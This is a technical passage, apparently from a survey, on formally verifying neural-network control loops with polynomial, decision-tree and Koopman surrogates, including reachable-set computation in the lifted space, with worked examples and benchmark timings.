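For ReLU the error bound is exact. ReLU is convex, so its Bernstein polynomial p lies on or above it, and the gap is largest at zero, where it equals p(0). Shifting p down by p(0)/2 leaves an error of ±p(0)/2. On [−1, 1], degree 1 gives an error of ±¼, the same strip that a zonotope uses. Degree 2 gives p(z) = (z + 1)²/4 before the shift and an error of ±⅛ after it, and degree 4 gives an error of ±3/32.

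In the toy loop, degree 2 gives x⁺ = x/2 ± ⅛, and the enclosure after ten steps is ±0.009. This is tighter than the ±0.056 from linear bounds but looser than the result of fitting the whole network at once, because the two neurons' errors cancel in the network's output, while the layer-by-layer calculation adds their bounds.

Two refinements keep the intervals small. For smooth activations such as tanh, POLAR computes both a Taylor and a Bernstein polynomial and keeps whichever gives the smaller interval after substitution. The more accurate polynomial can give the larger interval. Huang and colleagues compare two approximations of the sigmoid, and the one with the smaller error produces an interval almost twice as wide after substitution. The other refinement stores each error interval together with the matrices that later layers apply to it, so the tool doesn't have to draw a new box around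 it at every layer, which would cause the same loss as in the rotating square. In one quadrotor run, this refinement alone made the final interval about eight times narrower and saved time.

On the plant with four state variables, POLAR took 19 to 32 seconds per network, while a GPU version of ReachNN took between 19 minutes and 3.7 hours. On the quadrotor, which has twelve state variables and a controller with three layers of 64 neurons, POLAR finished all 50 steps in 21 minutes. Verisig 2.0, an earlier layer-by-layer tool, needed more than five hours for the first three steps, and at the fourth its error intervals reached 10¹⁵. With polynomials of degree 4, an initial set eight times as wide still took almost five times as long.

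These results date from 2021, and *POLAR-Express* (2023) is a successor. For comparison, CORA took 33 seconds on a quadrotor problem of the same size in the 2026 competition, though on a different machine. CORA's polynomial zonotopes similarly record how the current state depends polynomially on earlier uncertainties. Using a surrogate this way differs little from verifying the network directly, because the polynomial is rebuilt for each set and nobody analyses it as a controller in its own right.

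### A smaller network

A smaller network can also stand in for a large one. Pruning or retraining produces a smaller network easily, but without an error bound. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Control Systems Using Guaranteed Neural Network Model Reduction* (Xiang and Shao, 2023) computes the bound by joining the two networks into one. They run side by side on the same input x, and a final layer subtracts their outputs to give π(x) − π̂(x), where π̂ is the small network. If their depths differ, extra layers that pass their input on unchanged make up the difference. An ordinary network verifier can enclose the joined network's outputs over a region, and the largest norm in that enclosure is a valid δ.

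The joined network is larger than the original, so this check is harder than bounding the original's output once. It can still save time overall because one check covers the whole region, whereas reachability analysis has to bound the controller's output at every step. The analysis then uses the small network and enlarges its output set by δ at each step. Xiang and Shao report that this significantly reduced computing time for an adaptive cruise control system.

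In their paper, they define the distance ρ between the networks as the largest difference in output for the same input, but they enlarge the small network's output set by only ρ/2, and the radius has to be ρ. For example, if the original always outputs 1 and the small network always outputs 0, then ρ is 1, and a ball of radius ½ around 0 does not contain the original's output.

Checking the difference between two networks can be very slow. In 2025, Mathiesen and colleagues compressed a network with five layers of 1,024 neurons to one with five layers of 128, cutting the parameters from 4.2 million to about 67,000. Certifying that each output stays within 0.6 of the original's took 89 hours on a desktop processor and 3.5 million boxes. The network was a learned model of the Lorenz system, a chaotic system with three state variables, but the check would be the same for a controller.

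*Fully Automatic Neural Network Reduction for Formal Verification* (Ladner and Althoff, 2023) avoids the separate check by constructing a smaller network whose output set contains the original network's output for every input in a given set. The method passes the input set through the network and looks for neurons whose outputs barely vary. Suppose a sigmoid neuron's output stays between 0.98 and 1, and a neuron in the next layer receives it with weight 2. The first neuron then contributes between 1.96 and 2, so the method deletes it and adds the interval [1.96, 2] to the second neuron's bias.

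According to Ladner and Althoff, an earlier method that merged similar neurons kept 80 to 90% of the network's neurons once it had to provide formal error bounds. Their own method reduces the network to a fraction of its size, and verification time falls similarly, because the reduced network only has to be right for one set of inputs. This is also the method's main limitation in a closed loop, where the set changes at every step and the reduction generally has to be repeated. A neuron that is almost constant on a small set may also vary a lot on a larger one.

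### Networks trained to be easy to verify

*Distillation* means training one network, the student, to imitate another controller, the teacher. If the student will replace the teacher in the machine, it can also be trained to have a small Lipschitz constant.

Lowering the controller's Lipschitz bound L reduces the sampling needed, because the number of cells along each side of the box is proportional to L, and the total for m state variables is proportional to L^m. In the ReachNN work, Huang and colleagues had a controller for a pendulum on a cart with a Lipschitz bound of 874.5, and its error bound became too large by the tenth of 25 control steps. They trained a second network to reproduce the controller's outputs, with a penalty on the product of the norms of the weight matrices, and its Lipschitz bound was 14.7. With four state variables, the same precision then takes about 12 million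 times fewer cells. The second network controlled the system comparably well, and the computed sets were much tighter.

At randomly chosen training steps, Wang and colleagues instead shift the state in the direction that increases the imitation error fastest and train the student to give the teacher's output anyway. They also penalise large weights. For the oscillator mentioned earlier, this lowered the Lipschitz bound from 20.5 to 7.6. With two state variables, that reduces the number of cells about sevenfold. The rest of the roughly twentyfold saving in verification time presumably comes from the lower degree of the polynomials. On a plant with three state variables, the verifier ran out of memory after 12 steps with the ordinary student, but finished all 15 within minutes with the student trained this way.

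A controller can only be made so smooth, because it has to react strongly enough to stabilise the plant. For the plant x⁺ = 1.2x + u, the input near zero must change by more than 0.2 per unit of x for the state to shrink. No training method can therefore reduce the controller's Lipschitz constant L below 0.2 and still stabilise this plant.

Wang and colleagues prove results only for the student. The teacher, which they say current tools cannot verify, blends two existing controllers using weights that another network computes from the current state. In simulations from 500 random starting states, the teacher and student were about equally safe (98% and 98.8% for the oscillator), but this agreement gives no bound for untested states.

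In the tanh example, if an engineer replaces the network with the linear surrogate, the loop converges from every starting state, and this can be proved without inflation. If the network stays in place, the loop still diverges from states far enough from zero. The convergence proof therefore applies only when the surrogate is the controller running in the machine.

Replacing the controller is often the better option when it's allowed, because the proof doesn't have to account for the difference between the old controller and the new one. But tests of the old controller no longer count as tests of the new one. A later step may also still require an error bound. Wang and colleagues verify the student using a polynomial that has to stay close to it, even though the student doesn't have to stay close to the teacher.

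One could extend a proof about the student to the teacher by bounding the distance between them, as Xiang and Shao do. This is likely to work badly if the student was trained to be smooth, because it will differ most from the teacher where the teacher's output changes most sharply.

### Decision trees for controllers with a few fixed actions

Some controllers choose from a short list of actions, such as pushing left or right. The network scores each action, and the controller takes the one with the highest score. A small approximation error can then have a large effect. If the actions are −1, 0 and 1, a surrogate that slightly misplaces the boundary between two actions is off by at least 1 in the strip between its boundary and the network's, however thin that strip is.

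In *Exact and Cost-Effective Automated Transformation of Neural Network Controllers to Decision Tree Controllers*, Chang, Dahlin and colleagues (2023) build a decision tree that chooses the same action as the network in every state. Each branching point tests whether a linear function of the state is positive. The algorithm starts with the whole state space, finds a ReLU that is on for some states and off for others, and splits the space along the boundary between them. It repeats this in each part until every ReLU there is fixed. The network's score for each action is then a linear function of the state, and the algorithm keeps splitting until a single action has the highest score throughout each part. A linear program checks that each new part is non-empty, which removes branches that no state can reach.

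In their example, a network with one hidden neuron gives three actions the scores 0.001, 0 and ReLU(x₁), with ties going to the first action. The tree splits at x₁ = 0, where the ReLU switches on, and again at x₁ = 0.001, where the third score overtakes the first. States with x₁ ≤ 0.001 get the first action and all others get the third. The second action never has the highest score, so it doesn't appear in the tree.

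Since tree and network agree at every state, δ is zero and a proof about the tree applies to the network without inflation. Chang and colleagues verify the tree and keep the network in operation. (The equivalence assumes exact arithmetic. Near a boundary, rounding could still make the deployed network pick the other action.)

The tree can become large. For n state variables and h hidden layers of width w, the paper's bound on the tree's size grows like w^{nh}. Doubling the width of two hidden layers multiplies the bound by 16 with two state variables and by 256 with four. Every tree in the experiments took less than a minute to build, but the networks were small. Those the paper describes had at most a few layers, each with 32 neurons or fewer.

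Chang and colleagues tested two standard reinforcement-learning tasks. In MountainCar, a weak car must rock its way out of a valley, with two state variables and three actions. In CartPole, a cart must balance a pole, with four state variables and two actions. They computed reachable sets as boxes, a step or two at a time, with a solver that searches for values satisfying a logical formula. Verifying the tree instead of the network was up to 21 times faster for MountainCar over 200 steps and up to twice as fast for CartPole over 25. The network's formula needs a variable for every hidden neuron and the tree's needs none, so the tree's advantage grew as the networks got deeper. The speedup was probably smaller for CartPole because its two extra state variables make its trees grow faster.

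Chang and colleagues also tried encoding the whole horizon as a single formula, which avoids the error from drawing boxes but needs a copy of the controller for every step. Even for a MountainCar network with one hidden neuron, the solver exceeded its limit of 60,000 seconds beyond 38 steps. With the equivalent tree, it did so beyond 64 steps. For CartPole, the solver timed out beyond 10 steps with every controller. All these timings compare two descriptions of a controller within the same solver, and Chang and colleagues leave more extensive comparisons with other verification tools to future work.

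## Building a Koopman model of a loop that contains a neural network

Replacing the controller with a polynomial or a tree leaves the plant's equations nonlinear, so a verification tool still has to enclose their solutions at every step. A Koopman model can replace the plant and the controller together. The hard part is choosing observables in which one time step is close to a matrix multiplication.

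### The Koopman operator

The *Koopman operator* 𝒦 turns an observable g, a function of the state such as x₁², into its value one step later:

(𝒦g)(x) = g(F(x))

For example, if F(x) = 0.9x and g(x) = x², then 𝒦g is the function 0.81x². The operator is linear because it acts on functions instead of states. For any observables g and h and any numbers α and β,

𝒦(αg + βh)(x) = αg(F(x)) + βh(F(x)) = α(𝒦g)(x) + β(𝒦h)(x)

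This calculation does not require F to be linear, so F may contain a neural network. Bernard Koopman proposed the idea in the 1930s, according to *Koopman operator theory*, a tutorial for control engineers by Mezić, Cortés and colleagues (2026). However, the space of observables has infinitely many dimensions, and in general no finite matrix describes 𝒦 on all of it.

A finite matrix is enough if there is a finite list of observables whose values after one step are fixed linear combinations of their current values. Such a list spans an *invariant subspace*. If ψ(x) is the vector of these observables, then ψ(F(x)) = Aψ(x) for a fixed matrix A, and k steps of the loop multiply ψ(x) by A^k. The observables must also determine the physical state. This rules out using only the constant function 1, which spans an invariant subspace for every system but gives no information about the state.

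### A loop that becomes exactly linear

Take a plant with two state variables, of a form that Naderi and colleagues also use as an illustration:

x₁⁺ = 0.9x₁

x₂⁺ = 0.5(x₂ − x₁²) + u

With the linear controller u = −0.3x₂, the second equation becomes x₂⁺ = 0.2x₂ − 0.5x₁². The only nonlinear term is x₁², so we add it as a third observable. Its next value is (0.9x₁)² = 0.81x₁², which is a multiple of itself, so the list is closed. The matrix A is:

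| Next value of | x₁ | x₂ | x₁² |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| x₂ | 0 | 0.2 | −0.5 |
| x₁² | 0 | 0 | 0.81 |

At x₁ = 0.5 and x₂ = 0.4, the lifted state is (0.5, 0.4, 0.25). Multiplying it by A gives (0.45, −0.045, 0.2025), and the original equations give the same x₁ and x₂. The eigenvalues of A are 0.9, 0.2 and 0.81, all smaller than 1, so this nonlinear loop converges to zero from every starting state.

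### Why a neural controller usually breaks this

Now let a one-neuron network control the plant, with u = −0.3·tanh(x₂). If we keep the matrix A, its first and third rows are still exact, but its prediction of x₂ is off by 0.3(x₂ − tanh(x₂)). For |x₂| ≤ 0.5, this residual is at most about 0.0114 in magnitude.

Adding tanh(x₂) as a fourth observable removes the error in x₂ but creates a new one. The next value of tanh(x₂) is

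tanh(0.5x₂ − 0.5x₁² − 0.3·tanh(x₂))

which is not a linear combination of the four observables. If we add this function too, its own next value contains another layer of tanh, and so on without end. A ReLU network causes the same problem with kinks, because each step of the loop can put new ones in new places. Exact closure survives only in special cases, for instance if the network happens to be linear on the whole region.

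Even a linear controller can break closure. *Policy-Conditioned Koopman Representations for Parameterized Closed-Loop Systems* (Krishnan and Deka, 2026) describes a similar plant in continuous time in which the input acts on x₁ instead of x₂. Without control, x₁, x₂ and x₁² are again enough. Once the input depends on x₂, the derivative of x₁² contains x₁x₂, whose derivative contains x₁³ and x₂², and the degrees keep rising.

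Exact linearity is easier to achieve if the state doesn't have to be a linear combination of the observables. In the example with the network, setting x₁ = 0 gives x₂⁺ = h(x₂) = 0.5x₂ − 0.3·tanh(x₂). Near zero, h(x₂) is almost exactly 0.2x₂. Applying h k times and dividing the result by 0.2^k gives, as k grows, a limit φ(x₂) that satisfies φ(h(x₂)) = 0.2φ(x₂), so this single observable evolves exactly linearly. But φ(0.25) is about 0.258 and φ(0.5) is about 0.560, so φ is not proportional to x₂, and recovering x₂ from it takes a nonlinear function. Methods that learn Koopman models search for coordinates like φ. Such coordinates may not exist for every loop, and Krishnan and Deka note that they can fail to exist when a loop has several equilibria.

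### Fitting the matrix to data

*Extended dynamic mode decomposition* (EDMD) fits the matrix to recorded steps of the loop. An engineer chooses the observables, collects pairs of states x_j and y_j = F(x_j), and puts the lifted vectors ψ(x_j) and ψ(y_j) into the columns of two matrices, Ψ_X and Ψ_Y. EDMD then picks the A that minimises the sum of squared errors:

A = argmin ‖Ψ_Y − AΨ_X‖² = Ψ_YΨ_Xᵀ(Ψ_XΨ_Xᵀ)⁻¹

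If the inverse doesn't exist, a pseudo-inverse takes its place. Each row of A contains the coefficients of an ordinary linear regression that predicts the next value of one observable from the current values of all of them.

Suppose the data for the loop with the tanh network evenly cover a box with |x₂| ≤ 0.5, and the observables are again x₁, x₂ and x₁². EDMD changes the 0.2 in the matrix to about 0.214, which reduces the largest residual from 0.0114 to 0.0044. A coefficient of 0.217 would reduce it to 0.0028, but EDMD uses least squares, which minimises the average squared error rather than the largest error.

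Choosing more observables doesn't always help. Mezić and colleagues measure how far a list is from being closed by its *invariance proximity*, the largest relative error that any linear combination of the list can have after one step. Their example is x₁⁺ = 0.9x₁, x₂⁺ = 0.4(sin(x₂) + x₁²) + 0.01x₂², with both variables between −1 and 1:

- With 1, x₁ and x₁², the error is zero, but the model leaves out x₂.
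- Adding x₂ gives an error of 4.8%.
- Adding x₂² as well raises it to 82.3%.

With enough data, an extra observable can only improve the best one-step fit for x₂, so the last figure does not mean that the one-step prediction of x₂ becomes worse. But the matrix predicts x₂² badly, and that error enters the prediction of x₂ at the next step.

The tutorial's experiments on a Duffing oscillator show the same effect. With 25 training pairs, polynomials up to degree four had the lowest average one-step error of three kinds of observables, but their long-term predictions were poor. Mezić and colleagues reduced the long-term error by extracting the physical state every four steps and lifting it again, which restores relations such as the third coordinate being the square of the first. Re-lifting is nonlinear, so a verifier that uses it loses part of the advantage of a linear model.

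A simple check for closure is to fit a second matrix Ã that predicts backwards in time. If the observables span an invariant subspace, Ã inverts the forward matrix A, so AÃ = I. Otherwise, the square root of the largest eigenvalue of I − AÃ equals the invariance proximity on the data.

### Learned encoders and decoders

Instead of choosing observables by hand, one can train a neural network to produce them. This network, the *encoder*, plays the part of ψ. A second network, the *decoder* η, maps the lifted state back to the physical state. Training adjusts both networks and the matrix A together on recorded trajectories x₀, x₁, …, x_H. Krishnan and Deka's training objective includes three main losses:

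- The reconstruction loss |η(ψ(x₀)) − x₀|² keeps the encoder from giving different states the same lifted vector.
- The prediction loss averages |η(A^kψ(x₀)) − x_k|² over k = 1, …, H. It lifts the state once, applies the matrix k times and compares the decoded result with the true state.
- The linearity loss averages |A^kψ(x₀) − ψ(x_k)|² over the same steps, so that the lifted states themselves follow the matrix. On its own, an encoder that maps every state to zero would minimise it.

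The prediction and linearity losses cover many steps because even a small one-step error can grow when the matrix is applied repeatedly. Krishnan and Deka also penalise large matrix entries and train a second matrix to predict backwards in time, much like the closure check above.

Their error bound has the same form as the earlier one for accumulated error. The error in the lifted state grows with powers of the matrix norm, the decoder can amplify it, and the reconstruction error is then added. Each constant in the bound is a maximum over a region, but training only reduces averages over samples. Even a well-trained model therefore needs a separate bound on its residual before it can support a proof.

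A learned decoder also makes verification harder. If the state variables are among the observables, the verifier can recover the physical state from the lifted state with a fixed matrix. With a neural decoder, it has to pass every set of lifted states through a network again before comparing it with the unsafe states.

### Modelling the whole loop or only the plant

One of the two basic ways to treat the controller is to fit the model to the whole loop F, as in the examples so far. The verifier then never has to bound the network, but the residual includes the network's nonlinearity, and any change to the controller requires a new model.

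The other is to lift only the plant and leave the network in the loop. In the two-state example this gives an exact model for any input:

x₂⁺ = 0.5x₂ − 0.5x₁² + u

The residual of 0.0114 is gone, even with the tanh network, because the model no longer tries to represent tanh. The verifier has to bound tanh(x₂) at every step instead. (Some methods avoid this by replacing the network with a policy that is linear in the lifted state.)

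According to Mezić and colleagues, a plant has an exact linear model z⁺ = Az + Bu only if a linear change of coordinates can split its state into two parts. The first part evolves independently of the input and has a closed list of observables that includes all the system's nonlinear terms. The second depends only linearly on itself and on the input. In the example, x₁ is the first part and x₂ the second. If the input acted on x₁ instead, so that x₁⁺ = 0.9x₁ + u, the next value of x₁² would be 0.81x₁² + 1.8x₁u + u², which no linear model can represent.

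More general forms can handle such terms. A *bilinear* model adds products of the inputs and the lifted state, which covers 1.8x₁u but not u², unless u² is an extra input. An input-dependent model z⁺ = A(u)z lets the matrix vary with u in any way. A fourth form lifts the input with its own observables and multiplies each of them by each observable of the state.

Mezić and colleagues compared all four on a Duffing oscillator, where the input enters linearly, and on an electric motor, where it enters through 2·tanh(u·cos(u)). The table shows the average distance between predicted and true states along a trajectory, for the median and the worst of ten test runs. The motor's errors are in rescaled units.

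| Model | Oscillator, median | Oscillator, worst | Motor, median | Motor, worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1.06 | 2.11 | 0.276 | 0.425 |
| Bilinear | 0.52 | 1.62 | 0.272 | 0.316 |
| Lifted input | 0.55 | 2.98 | 0.011 | 0.020 |
| Input-dependent matrix | 0.74 | 1.05 | 0.012 | 0.024 |

On the motor, the two general forms are more than ten times as accurate. On the oscillator, the bilinear model has the lowest median error, but the input-dependent matrix has the lowest error in the worst run, which matters more for safety. The input-dependent matrix multiplies the input with only 6 of the 15 observables, so it has fewer coefficients to get wrong. The general forms make set computation harder, because multiplying an uncertain input by an uncertain state is nonlinear.

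A plant model fitted to data from a running controller can match the data perfectly and still get the effect of the input wrong. Suppose all the data come from the loop with u = −0.3x₂. Then x₂⁺ = 0.5x₂ − 0.5x₁² + u fits perfectly, but so does x₂⁺ = 0.2x₂ − 0.5x₁², which has no input term. Regression can't distinguish the two models because u is always proportional to x₂. A network that is nearly linear where the data lie causes nearly the same problem, so the data for a plant model should include inputs that the controller would not produce.

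### Using the matrices to interpret a policy

Koopman models can also help to interpret what a policy has learned. Redman (2026) tests this in *Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Model Behavior via Koopman with Control*. He trained policies on three standard tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, swinging up a two-link pendulum and landing a spacecraft. At regular intervals during training, he recorded 100 trials and fitted a linear model z⁺ = Az + Bu, using several past states as the lifted state. He then tracked the size of the largest eigenvalue of A and the number of directions of the lifted space that the inputs can influence, which is the rank of the *controllability matrix*.

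In some cases these numbers changed before the reward did. On the cart-pole task, the reward for policies trained with one of two algorithms improved little over the first 1,000 epochs, but in the later part of that period the largest eigenvalue fell and the rank rose. When Redman continued the training, the reward began to climb and had improved greatly by epoch 1,600.

The meaning of the largest eigenvalue depends on the task. Redman interprets a smaller value as greater stability for the lander, but as a sign of useful transient motion for the pendulum, which has to swing its free end upwards. The data come from policies in operation, so the regression may have trouble separating A from B, although choosing actions partly at random reduces this problem. The models fit the recorded trajectories closely on average, but there is no bound on their error elsewhere, so the eigenvalues can't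 prove that a policy is safe.

### One model for a family of controllers

Redman fits a new model for every policy he examines, whereas Krishnan and Deka train a single model for a family of controllers. A vector θ holds the controller's adjustable parameters, such as its gains, and the encoder, the matrix and the decoder all depend on θ. For a fixed θ, the model predicts as before, applying the same matrix at every step.

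In the two-state example with u = −θx₂, only one entry of the matrix depends on θ, and it equals 0.5 − θ. In other families, different controllers need different observables. Krishnan and Deka construct a plant in which one controller adds a multiple of x₁² to x₂⁺ and another adds a multiple of x₂² to x₁⁺. The first loop has an exact linear model in x₁, x₂ and x₁², and the second has one in x₁, x₂ and x₂². No single list of three observables that includes the state works for both.

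They don't expect the model to be accurate for every θ, so they search for a region where it is. The procedure, which they call test-and-shrink, has these steps:

1. Train a first model on controllers from the full parameter range.
2. Sample values of θ and simulate the true loop for 12 steps from a fixed set of initial states. Keep a value if the relative prediction error never exceeds 15% and the true trajectory respects the operating constraints.
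3. Take the convex hull of the values that passed, sample new ones inside it, and repeat the test until the hull stops shrinking or enough of the samples pass.
4. Train a final model on controllers from this hull and test 1,500 new values. Accept the hull if at least 95% pass; otherwise shrink it further.

Krishnan and Deka tested the final models on six benchmarks. The table gives the largest relative error within 12 steps, averaged over 30 new controllers with 20 initial states each. For comparison, it includes an earlier method in which only the matrix depends on θ, and an EDMD model fitted at the centre of the region and used unchanged for every controller.

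| Benchmark | Everything depends on θ | Only the matrix does | One EDMD model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Van der Pol oscillator | 3.6% | 0.6% | 21.4% |
| Slow manifold | 2.4% | 1.1% | 11.3% |
| Two-link arm | 5.6% | 6.1% | 9.2% |
| Cart-pole | 3.9% | 134.6% | 7.6% |
| Simulated inverted pendulum | 7.8% | 8.0% | 58.1% |
| Simulated double pendulum | 4.3% | 87.7% | 16.0% |

The new model is the only one with a mean error below 15% on all six. That result is weaker than it looks, because the test controllers come from regions where this model had already met a 15% error limit (20% for the arm, where the search did not converge at 15%). The regions may also be fairly uniform, since a single EDMD model that ignores θ has an error of only 7.6% on the cart-pole.

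A more controlled comparison suggests that θ-dependent observables matter less than the table implies. Krishnan and Deka trained two versions of their own model that differed only in whether the encoder and decoder received θ. On the cart-pole, the error was 3.65% with θ and 4.68% without it, so most of the earlier method's 134.6% error must have other causes. On the Van der Pol oscillator, the version without θ was slightly better.

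Accurate prediction does not imply stability. A model can correctly predict that a pole is starting to fall, and the controller will still pass the test if the trajectory stays within the constraints. On the cart-pole, the test covers only 0.6 seconds, in steps of 0.05 seconds, so a slow instability may not show up. Controllers selected using the model stabilised all six systems in simulation from the tested initial state, but there is no proof that they do so in general. There is also no guarantee for untested values of θ inside the accepted region.

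The method allows θ to be the weights of a neural network, but the controllers in the experiments have only four to six parameters. Scaling up would be difficult. A network with four inputs, two hidden layers of 64 neurons and one output has 4,545 weights and biases. A convex hull in that many dimensions needs at least 4,546 points to have any volume, three times as many as the procedure samples in its final test. A finished network has a fixed θ, so an ordinary model of its loop is enough to verify it.

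### Why the data must come from the policy under test

A model of the whole loop describes the loop that produced its data, so each training pair must use the input that the policy under test would choose, u = π(x). With a simulator, an engineer can start from any state, apply the policy for one step and record the result. The choice of starting states also affects the model. In the tanh example, data from |x₂| ≤ 0.5 give a coefficient of 0.214. Data spread evenly over |x₂| ≤ 3 give 0.363, because tanh flattens for large x₂ and the controller is relatively weaker there. For states with |x₂| ≤ 0.5, the second model's error reaches 0.07, sixteen times the first model's.

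The data for a model that takes external inputs don't have to come from the policy, but they must cover the states that the policy reaches. *Koopman-based surrogate modeling for reinforcement-learning-control of Rayleigh-Bénard convection* (Plotzki and Peitz, 2026) shows what happens when they don't. The simulated system is a fluid layer heated from below, which forms rotating convection cells. A policy sets the temperatures of 12 heaters to reduce the heat carried by the moving fluid. Performance is measured by the *Nusselt number*, which is 1 when heat travels by conduction alone and higher with more convection.

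Plotzki and Peitz trained two surrogates, each with a learned encoder, a linear step and a learned decoder. They trained the first on 3,300 simulated episodes with random heater settings. They trained the second on data from a policy that was learning at the same time, so that data changed as the policy improved. They then used each surrogate as a fast environment for training new policies and tested those policies in the full simulation.

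Without control, the Nusselt number was 4.00. Policies trained on the random-action surrogate reduced it to 3.31, those trained on the policy-aware surrogate to 2.97, and those trained in the full simulation to 2.74. All the policies learned to merge the four initial convection cells into two larger ones. Random heater settings rarely produce two-cell states, and the random-action surrogate could not predict them. Policies trained on it stopped improving once those states became important.

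The policy-aware surrogate could predict two-cell states but was less accurate in the initial four-cell states, where it overestimated how chaotic the flow was. Plotzki and Peitz suspect that it had adapted too closely to the actions of a trained policy. A surrogate for verification has to be accurate in both kinds of state, because its reachable sets start in the initial states and then cover the states the policy drives the system into.

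## Computing reachable sets in the lifted space

A fitted matrix A predicts one trajectory at a time. Verification has to follow every state of the initial set X₀ at once, which takes four stages:

1. Lift the initial set. Z₀ is the set of all vectors ψ(x) with x in X₀.
2. Multiply by the matrix. After k steps the lifted set is Z_k = A^k Z₀.
3. Return to the original coordinates. If the state variables are among the observables, a fixed matrix M picks them out, and the predicted states form the set MZ_k.
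4. Check whether MZ_k intersects the unsafe set U.

When the observables include the state variables, only the first stage is nonlinear, and most of the research is about carrying it out without losing too much precision.

### Why propagation is cheap

The Koopman matrix maps a zonotope exactly to another zonotope with the same number of generators, so the tool never has to merge generators. With 131 observables, advancing the centre or one generator by a step takes about 17,000 multiplications. Bak, Bogomolov and colleagues (2021), in *Reachability of Black-Box Nonlinear Systems after Koopman Operator Linearization*, point out that methods for linear systems remain efficient with thousands of variables or more.

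The tool can also apply A^k to Z₀ directly, so it doesn't have to enclose the previous step's over-approximation. In the earlier example with 10% stretching per step, slack e from the lifting then grows to at most 117e after 50 steps, compared with 1,164e when every step adds another e.

The safety check also takes little computation. The maximum of a linear function hᵀz over a zonotope with centre c and generators g₁, …, g_m is hᵀc + |hᵀg₁| + … + |hᵀg_m|. If U consists of the states where hᵀz exceeds a limit, the zonotope touches U exactly when this maximum exceeds the limit, which can be checked in one pass over the generators.

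### A box of states becomes a curved set

With the linear controller u = −0.3x₂, the observables x₁, x₂ and x₁² describe the earlier two-state loop exactly. If x₁ starts between 0.4 and 0.5 and x₂ between 0.3 and 0.4, the third lifted coordinate ranges from 0.16 to 0.25. The midpoint between a lifted state with x₁ = 0.4 and one with x₁ = 0.5 has x₁ = 0.45 and a third coordinate of 0.205. But 0.45² is 0.2025, so this midpoint is not the lifting of any state. The lifted set is a curved sheet and therefore not convex. Boxes and zonotopes are always convex, so any that enclose the lifted set must also include vectors that correspond to no state.

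How many it includes depends on its shape. A box bounds x₁² by [0.16, 0.25] and loses the link to x₁. A slanted enclosure keeps most of it. The straight line through the two end points is 0.9x₁ − 0.2, and the parabola lies at most 0.0025 below it, so

x₁² = 0.9x₁ + r, with r between −0.2025 and −0.2

The remaining uncertainty has width 0.0025 instead of 0.09. The corresponding zonotope is x₁ = 0.45 + 0.05β₁ and x₁² = 0.20375 + 0.045β₁ + 0.00125β₃, where both coordinates share β₁.

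Suppose the requirement is that x₁ + x₂ must not exceed 0.31 after two steps. Squaring the matrix A gives this sum in terms of the initial values:

0.81x₁ + 0.04x₂ − 0.505x₁²

| Enclosure of the lifted set | Smallest sum | Largest sum |
|---|---|---|
| Box | 0.2098 | 0.3402 |
| Slanted | 0.2552 | 0.2960 |
| Exact | 0.2552 | 0.2948 |

The slanted enclosure proves the requirement with a margin, but the box does not prove it because it includes the impossible combination x₁ = 0.5 and x₁² = 0.16.

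For an initial range of width w, the slanted strip around x₁² has width w²/4. Halving the range therefore makes the strip four times narrower but only roughly halves the box's uncertainty. The box approximation also gets worse with more observables. If 131 observables all depend on four state variables, the lifted set is a four-dimensional surface, but a box treats all 131 coordinates as independent.

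### Backward constraints and splitting

Bak and colleagues were the first to propose reachability algorithms for linear dynamics with a nonlinear initial set. At each time step k, their most direct method uses dReal, a solver that searches for values satisfying a set of constraints, to check whether any x in X₀ puts MA^kψ(x) in U, without first enclosing the lifted initial set. Only the lifting ψ is nonlinear, but this is enough to make the search slow. For polynomial observables, the theoretically complete method takes time that is doubly exponential in the number of variables, and with sines and cosines the problem may be undecidable. dReal avoids this by allowing a small tolerance, and Bak and colleagues treat borderline cases as potentially unsafe.

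A first check that takes less compute bounds each observable by interval arithmetic, which gives a box in the lifted space. A linear program then tests whether the box can reach U at step k. If it can't, the model is safe at that step. If it can, the tool calls dReal to find out whether the violation is real or comes from the loose box.

*Hyperplane backpropagation* avoids many of these calls by working backwards from U. If the condition qᵀz ≤ r describes part of the unsafe set at step k, the starting points that reach it satisfy ((A^k)ᵀq)ᵀz ≤ r. The tool uses this condition to discard starting states that cannot reach U, lifts the smaller set again, and repeats.

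In the example, a violation requires 0.81x₁ + 0.04x₂ − 0.505x₁² to exceed 0.31. Since x₂ is at most 0.4 and x₁² is at least 0.16, x₁ must exceed 0.4627. Then x₁² is at least 0.2141, so x₁ must exceed 0.4964. Another round raises this threshold to 0.5166, which is outside the initial set. This proves, using only boxes, that no starting state violates the requirement.

If the set stops shrinking before it is empty, the algorithm splits it in half along the widest variable and applies backpropagation to each half. After a chosen number of splits, it stops splitting and calls dReal on what is left. In the example, splitting alone would also work, with x₁ divided into 0.4 to 0.45, 0.45 to 0.475 and 0.475 to 0.5.

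Bak and colleagues tested this on four systems: a pair of coupled Van der Pol oscillators with four state variables, a biological model with seven, and a steam governor and the chaotic Roessler system with three each. They fitted models with 70 to 131 observables to simulated trajectories, without using the systems' equations. For each system, they moved the unsafe set closer in small steps. The table compares their full algorithm with dReal alone and with Flow*, which works on the original differential equations.

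| System | Unsafe set | Flow* | dReal alone | Backpropagation and splitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coupled oscillators | farthest | 251 s | 788 s | 0.57 s |
| Coupled oscillators | nearest | 1,665 s | 557 s | 18.5 s |
| Biological model | farthest | 261 s | 471 s | 0.59 s |
| Biological model | nearest | 239 s | 427 s | 179 s |
| Steam governor | farthest | 61 s | 197 s | 183 s |
| Steam governor | nearest | 78 s | 29 s | 18.5 s |
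| Roessler | farthest | 55 s | 181 s | 9.5 s |
| Roessler | nearest | 55 s | 175 s | 3.5 s |

The algorithm is fastest when it doesn't need dReal, as with the biological model when the unsafe set is far away. Bak and colleagues describe it as up to 1,000 times faster than both Flow* and dReal alone. In their timings, the largest speedup is about 1,400 times over dReal alone but only about 440 times over Flow*, and Flow* is faster on one steam governor instance.

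Splitting doesn't always save time. *Scalable Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Potomkin, 2024), a thesis that includes this work, reports times for different numbers of splits on the coupled oscillators. Allowing five levels of splitting cut the time for a safe instance from 191 to 117 seconds but raised it for an unsafe instance from 38 to 74 seconds, because no amount of splitting can prove an unsafe model safe.

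The initial sets in these tests are only 0.02 to 0.1 wide in each variable, which keeps the lifted sets nearly flat. Larger sets would need more splitting. None of the four systems contains a neural network.

### How far the fitted models were off

The comparison with Flow* is also uneven because Flow* encloses the solutions of the real equations, while the other methods enclose the solutions of a fitted model without accounting for its error. The other methods therefore prove safety only for the model.

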